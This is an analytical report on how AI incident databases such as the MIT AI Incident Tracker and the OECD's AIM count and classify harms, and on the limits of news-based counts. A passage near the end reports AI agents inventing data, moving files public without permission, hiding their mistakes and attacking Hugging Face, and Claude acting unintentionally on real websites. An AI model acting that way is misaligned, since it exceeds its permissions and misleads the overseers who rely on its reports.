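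The team now says on the Tracker's chart pages that the tool's labels match expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that supports this. Two reviewers independently labelled ten incidents and settled their differences, and the team then compared eight language models' labels with the agreed ones. Every model beat the human baseline on the causal labels. Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the baseline on all five of the Tracker's taxonomies after the team revised the instructions for one, the risk levels in the EU AI Act.

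This is encouraging for the labels on cause, but the sample is tiny. For domains, a single incident changes the score by ten percentage points. On severity, the two experts' agreement was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so matching it is not much of an achievement. The comparison also favours the models, because each expert helped write the consensus and would usually agree with it more than with the other expert's independent labels. A model could therefore reach the baseline while being less accurate than either expert.

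The team tested its revised instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to revise them, and it has announced a larger study. The Tracker's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, still says nobody has completed a systematic validation.

Some models are also inconsistent. In the pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer to the same incident 94 percent of the time on average, while Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, did so 69 percent of the time. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reduced this problem in its study of the AIID by classifying each incident three times and keeping the categories that came up at least twice. Repetition removes random errors but not mistakes that a model makes every time.

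In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind of labelling with different models. They used a benchmark of 2,285 incidents that experts had checked, and held back a fifth for testing. Models working from instructions alone chose the right intent label 71 to 75 percent of the time and the right entity label 65 to 69 percent. Extra training raised the best scores to 79 and 82 percent.

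With errors on that scale, the true share of intentional incidents, reported as about half, could easily be a majority or a minority. The lead of malicious actors over failures is more secure, because even with no errors in the other direction, more than a fifth of the records labelled malicious in the June 2026 export would have to belong in the failures domain to erase it.

The choice of news sources may affect the results more than labelling errors do. Zhang and colleagues applied the MIT domains to 54,386 groups of news reports, each meant to represent one event. Lack of capability or robustness was the most frequent subdomain, at 20 percent, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 18 percent and fraud at 12 percent. About two-thirds of the reports came from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI.

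## The OECD monitor and the limits of counting news

In 2025, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) found about as many incidents in an average month as the AIID recorded in the whole year. AIM uses software to collect incidents, while the AIID uses editors. AIM's totals therefore don't depend on what one person searches for, but they still depend on what the press chooses to report.

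### How the monitor finds events

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights (including labour and intellectual property rights), property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Because the definition of an incident covers both use and malfunction, an event can count as one without anyone deciding which of the two caused the harm.

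The OECD adopted its current method in November 2024. It has five steps:

1. **Retrieval.** Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same event and tags them by subject. AIM takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. **Filtering.** A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the event summaries and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
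3. **Checking.** The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the majority decides. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, AIM records a hazard, even if the summary suggested an incident.
4. **Labelling.** Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and labels from three articles by highly ranked outlets.
5. **Merging.** The software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belong with the new one.

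The OECD says in one place that its monitor finds around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it finds around 30. The lower figure is closer to its published monthly counts.

Merging articles into events works poorly for long-running stories. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will likely appear as a separate event. A scandal that returns to the news as a lawsuit can count twice. Simultaneous coverage can also produce duplicates. In early December 2026, AIM's front page had two records that appear to describe the same AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks. One of them also covered a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, and the AI-written explanation in that record treated the simulation as actual harm.

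The OECD monitor's front page gave a total of about 19,533 incidents and hazards, but many of these are not harms. Eight of the 20 records at the top of the page were hazards, including a forecast of a collapse in asset prices, a rumour that an AI laboratory had broken a common form of encryption, and a plan to put a data centre in orbit.

### Themes instead of causes

AIM's labels cover the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the industry, the country and the task the system performed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares several incident collections and likewise lists AIM's main fields as harm, severity, stakeholders and geography. AIM has no field for whether a human or an AI caused the harm, or whether anyone intended it. Its "robustness and digital security" label does not necessarily indicate that a system failed, because AIM also applies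 it to cyberattacks in which the attackers' AI apparently worked very well.

Anyone who wants to know the cause of an incident has to read the stories. At least seven of the 12 incidents among those 20 records involved people using AI to deceive, attack, exploit or spy on others. In one, police in Indiana arrested a state trooper for allegedly using an AI licence-plate reader to track her ex-husband's car. None of the 12 was a plain malfunction. The closest was a lawsuit in which New Mexico alleges that xAI ignored warnings and failed to stop its chatbot Grok from generating sexual images of children, but the users may have wanted those images. Two days of news are far too few to establish what proportion of incidents involve misuse rather than malfunction.

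The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) analyses a much longer period of coverage and sorts it into 14 themes. Monthly incidents rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025. The shares for synthetic media and AI-enabled fraud grew, while the share for autonomous vehicles fell. The count rose to 435 at the start of 2026, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

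Some of this growth could come from the change in method. AIM used older machine-learning techniques until November 2024, and in 2025 the OECD was still reclassifying earlier events.

The shift in themes fits the MIT Tracker's finding that malicious use is a growing share of incidents. Fraud is nearly always deliberate, and most stories about autonomous vehicles concern failures. Other themes are harder to classify as failure or misuse. Child safety could include both a teenager who makes fake nude images of a classmate and a chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice. Privacy could include both stolen data and careless product design. The themes therefore can't be added up into separate totals for failure and misuse. AIM also isn't an independent check on the MIT Tracker, because both rely heavily on the same kind of press coverage.

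### Why a falling share can hide a rising count

The OECD reports trends in "proportional media coverage", meaning each theme's share of the total. Since the total grew about three and a half times between 2022 and 2025, a theme could lose much of its share even as its number of incidents rose.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that autonomous vehicles accounted for 20 percent of incidents in 2022 and 10 percent in 2025:

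- 2022: 20% of 92 = 18.4 incidents a month
- 2025: 10% of 324 = 32.4 incidents a month

The vehicle share halves, but the number of vehicle incidents rises by 76 percent. That number would fall only if the share dropped below 5.7 percent (18.4 divided by 324). A smaller share is therefore weak evidence that vehicles fail less often, because a large increase in deepfake incidents would also lower it. The share is still the relevant measure for the failure thesis.

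The same arithmetic applies to incidents as a share of all AI news. AIM finds roughly 10 incidents and hazards among 1,000 AI events a day, or 1 percent. If both numbers tripled, there would be 30 incidents and hazards a day, but the share would still be 1 percent. If AI events quadrupled while incidents and hazards tripled, the share would fall to 0.75 percent.

In a conference presentation in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI events remained stable. By December, the share had fallen, according to AIM's front page. A stable or falling share does not mean that AI became safer, because the total includes coverage of product launches, investment and regulation. A stock market boom could therefore lower the share of incidents without preventing any harm.

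### Rates need a measure of use

Engineers usually judge reliability by a rate. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the ability to perform an intended function consistently over a specified period and under specified conditions. News archives don't record how much people use a system, so calculating a rate requires a separate estimate of use, like the one Mengesha and colleagues made for chatbot conversations.

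Robotaxis show how much difference this makes. The AIID's records of vehicles and robots more than doubled between two quarterly batches in 2026, partly because of the material its editor was working through at the time. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). It found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. A list of robotaxi crashes could look much the same even if the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

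Waymo's figure comes from the company, and it is not a failure rate either. It includes crashes that other drivers may have caused, and it leaves out the empty car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio, because nobody was hurt.

Most other AI systems have no equivalent of miles driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, uses business spending on access to AI models instead. Spending grew 25-fold from 2023 while lawsuits involving frontier AI grew roughly threefold, so lawsuits per dollar fell to about 12 percent of their earlier level. The paper makes a similar comparison for AIID incidents. These ratios are poor measures of risk, because a scammer with a free video generator adds to the incidents but not to business spending. Lawsuits also take time to file, so today's cases may reflect AI use from a year or two ago.

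The lack of usage data doesn't skew the comparison between failure and misuse, because that comparison is between two sets of harms.

### Harms the news does not pick up

AIM draws on outlets that the OECD considers reputable, and it bases each record on the more prominent of these outlets. That favours stories with a famous victim. The same 20 records included fake photographs of two South Korean actors on a date and a fake image of an Egyptian actress in poor health. Correcting for this would probably lower the share of misuse, but it would also remove some failures, because robotaxi crashes attract more attention than most software faults.

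Faults inside companies are harder for journalists to find. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months involving systems still under development. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The press covered these cases because the companies published them. If a company had a similar problem but no policy of disclosing it, the problem would not appear in AIM.

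Sometimes the company doesn't know either. Wheatley writes that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, several weeks later. Companies also often treat reliability data from their own testing as proprietary, Zheng and colleagues write.

Fuller disclosure by developers would probably raise the share of failures. The size of the change is unknown, because companies also keep quiet about misuse. A bank tricked into sending money by a deepfake of its finance director has little reason to announce it.

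Kumar and colleagues' registry gives some idea of what researchers find when they look beyond the news. It contains 487 records about AI agents, drawn from security advisories, company and researcher disclosures, court documents and the press, and it excludes deepfakes. In 184 of the records, someone suffered actual harm. Of these, 92 were attacks seen in real use, 87 were failures with no attacker, and five came from security research. Attacks and failures were therefore almost equally common, whereas deliberate harm outnumbered failure by almost two to one in the AIID batches from 2026.

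The difference suggests that misuse leads in news archives largely because of deepfakes. But 43 of the 184 cases involve vehicles, robots and similar machines that do not use generative AI. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, attacks lead 44 to 34. Kumar and colleagues caution that their counts "track who publishes" and cannot be used to estimate how common failures are. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could affect what they collect.

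Slow, widespread harms cause a different problem because they may have no specific date. AIM records them when someone writes an article or files a lawsuit. One December record covers farmland and water lost to data centres across the United States. Another covers a lawsuit against Google by parents from eight states, who allege that its Gemini tools in schools erode children's critical thinking.

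Better coverage of such harms would probably reduce the share of misuse, since few involve anyone who meant to hurt people. Whether it would increase the share of failures depends on the harm. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants is a failure, but a data centre that uses up a town's water may be working as planned.

### What lawsuits and insurance claims add

Court records can include some harms that newspapers miss. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) examined 559 US federal court opinions in disputes involving AI and compared them with the AIID. Intellectual property accounted for 29 percent of the opinions compared, but only 0.2 percent of the incidents. Discrimination accounted for about 5 percent of the opinions and 15 percent of the incidents. System failures made up 26 percent of the incidents and had no clear counterpart among the court case categories.

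Some of this contrast comes from the categories. The MIT taxonomy, which Yu and Hutson used for the incidents, has no domain for intellectual property, so disputes over training data are classified under other domains. Their percentages also match the older set of 988 labelled incidents, in which 0.2 percent is two records.

AI failures do appear in court opinions, but under other category names. Yu and Hutson put 217 of the 559 opinions in a category for AI used in legal proceedings, and most of those concern people submitting AI-generated documents. Many of the documents presumably contained invented citations or similar errors. Another 86 opinions fall under consumer protection, which includes claims that companies exaggerated what their AI could do. Raji and colleagues would call those communication failures, although a seller who lies about a product acts deliberately. The same category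 includes the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice, which are plainly misuse.

People are also more likely to sue if they can identify a defendant and afford a lawyer. Companies can sue each other over patents, but the victim of an anonymous deepfake scam may have nobody to sue. Counting lawsuits therefore probably understates misuse by strangers. Class actions let people sue over harms too small to pursue individually, and Yu and Hutson found 37 of them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, the plaintiff alleges that several employers used a hiring system that was biased against applicants over 40.

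Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits that shows a similar divide. Deepfakes are prominent among the harms and copyright among the lawsuits, while businesses that use other companies' AI rarely appear. Totals also vary widely depending on what researchers include. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Patent and copyright claims together made up 23 percent of them, so whether intellectual property dominates also depends on the sample.

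Losses from faulty AI tools may appear in insurance claims rather than in the news, but not labelled as AI losses. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AI ranks second among business risks in Allianz's annual survey but is not among the top 20 causes of claims. Allianz explains that AI losses are often filed under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and that most insurers cannot yet track them separately. Allianz has a commercial interest in the subject, but its explanation is reasonable. The balance between failure and misuse remains unknown, because losses from AI defects may be filed as product liability claims and losses from attacks as cyber claims, without being identified as AI losses in either case.

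### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reports could capture some of the incidents that journalists miss. Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some reports to the authorities. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act also sets out a reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Its definition of a serious incident covers incidents and malfunctions that lead to outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or breaches of fundamental rights.

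SB 53 is narrower. It covers developers of frontier models and "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. Judy Skene's losses to the fake Mark Carney would not qualify.

These laws do not yet give researchers a public set of cases to compare with AIM. Under the AI Act, reports go to regulators, who do not have to publish each one. California's emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but these may be too general to show whether a system failed or somebody misused it.

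*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out the OECD's common reporting format, with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. The OECD also plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM. CSET recommends that governments set up an incident reporting regime, partly to overcome the limits of current tracking.

California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report each "disengagement", when the car leaves autonomous mode and hands control to the driver, and the state publishes the data. Zheng and colleagues describe a study by Min and colleagues that combined these reports with mileage to compare companies, which would be impossible with news stories alone.

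Reports of this kind would still not give a neutral count of failure and misuse, because developers can report malfunctions in their products but scammers running open models at home will not report their misuse. Mandatory reporting would therefore tend to raise the recorded share of failures, even if the actual proportion had not changed.
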